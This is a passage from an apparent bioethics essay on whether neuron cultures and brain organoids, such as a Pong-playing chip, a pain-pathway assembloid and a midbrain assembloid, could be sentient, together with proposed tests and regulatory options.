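| Koplin and Savulescu | No | No, judging by its structure | Depends on the rest of its structure |
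| Croxford and Bayne | Open | Open | Not if isolated; perhaps if it can sense and act |
| Birch | No | No | Yes, if it regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles |

**A neuron chip playing a game.** R5 is the view most likely to include a culture like DishBrain, because it allows for sentience in brains very unlike a human one. But it still requires something that does the job of a midbrain, such as combining information about an animal's needs and surroundings to decide what to do. A culture that plays Pong receives the ball's position but has no needs that the game affects. It is also unclear which pulses, if any, would be bad for it, so there is no basis for a precaution.

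This verdict could change even if the cells stayed the same. If engineers made the neurons' supply of nutrients depend on their score, the system would have something like a need, and someone should reassess it before the experiment begins. That requires knowing what people are doing with the tissue, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that one company gives selected research groups access to organoids without requiring the groups to disclose how they will use them.

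**The pain-pathway assembloid** carries signals of harm to a cortical organoid, which makes it more worrying than the chip. But it has no brainstem to regulate arousal, and its cortical tissue is immature. None of the views from R1 to R5 gives a good reason to think it is currently sentient. Croxford and Bayne's argument about isolated organoids doesn't settle whether it is sentient, since the assembloid has sensory neurons.

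Even so, some precautions would take almost no effort. The team could expose the tissue to capsaicin only for as long as the experiment requires, and watch for any cycle of activity that persists without stimulation. Jackson suggests that if researchers created pain-like neural states to test a new painkiller, it might be important to find out whether the tissue could feel pain. The most important decision would be whether to add a brainstem, if someone later proposed it to make the model more realistic.

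**An assembloid with a working midbrain.** The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites a 2025 paper on organoids that combine tissue resembling the cerebrum, the midbrain and hindbrain, and the lining of blood vessels. These organoids still lack complete networks of vessels and long-range nerve fibres. They meet the brainstem rule only if their midbrain tissue regulates arousal.

To find out whether it does, researchers could record from such an assembloid for several weeks while keeping its temperature, light and nutrients constant. A working brainstem should make the cortical tissue alternate between long sleep-like and wake-like periods. Isolated cortex can also switch between bursts and silence, so the researchers would then briefly suppress activity in the brainstem tissue. If the longer cycle stopped and later returned, the brainstem tissue was probably driving it. The researchers would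 already have created a sentience candidate by then, so they should agree in advance on what to do if the result is positive.

Birch suggests that governments could ban the creation of that type of organoid, either for a fixed time or indefinitely, while still allowing simpler ones. Alternatively, they could license the research, with an ethics board weighing harms against benefits as it does for animal research. Licensing has fewer downsides when the alternative is an experiment on mice, while a ban has fewer when simpler tissue would do. For instance, a team that only wants to know how the thalamus connects to the cortex can leave out the brainstem.
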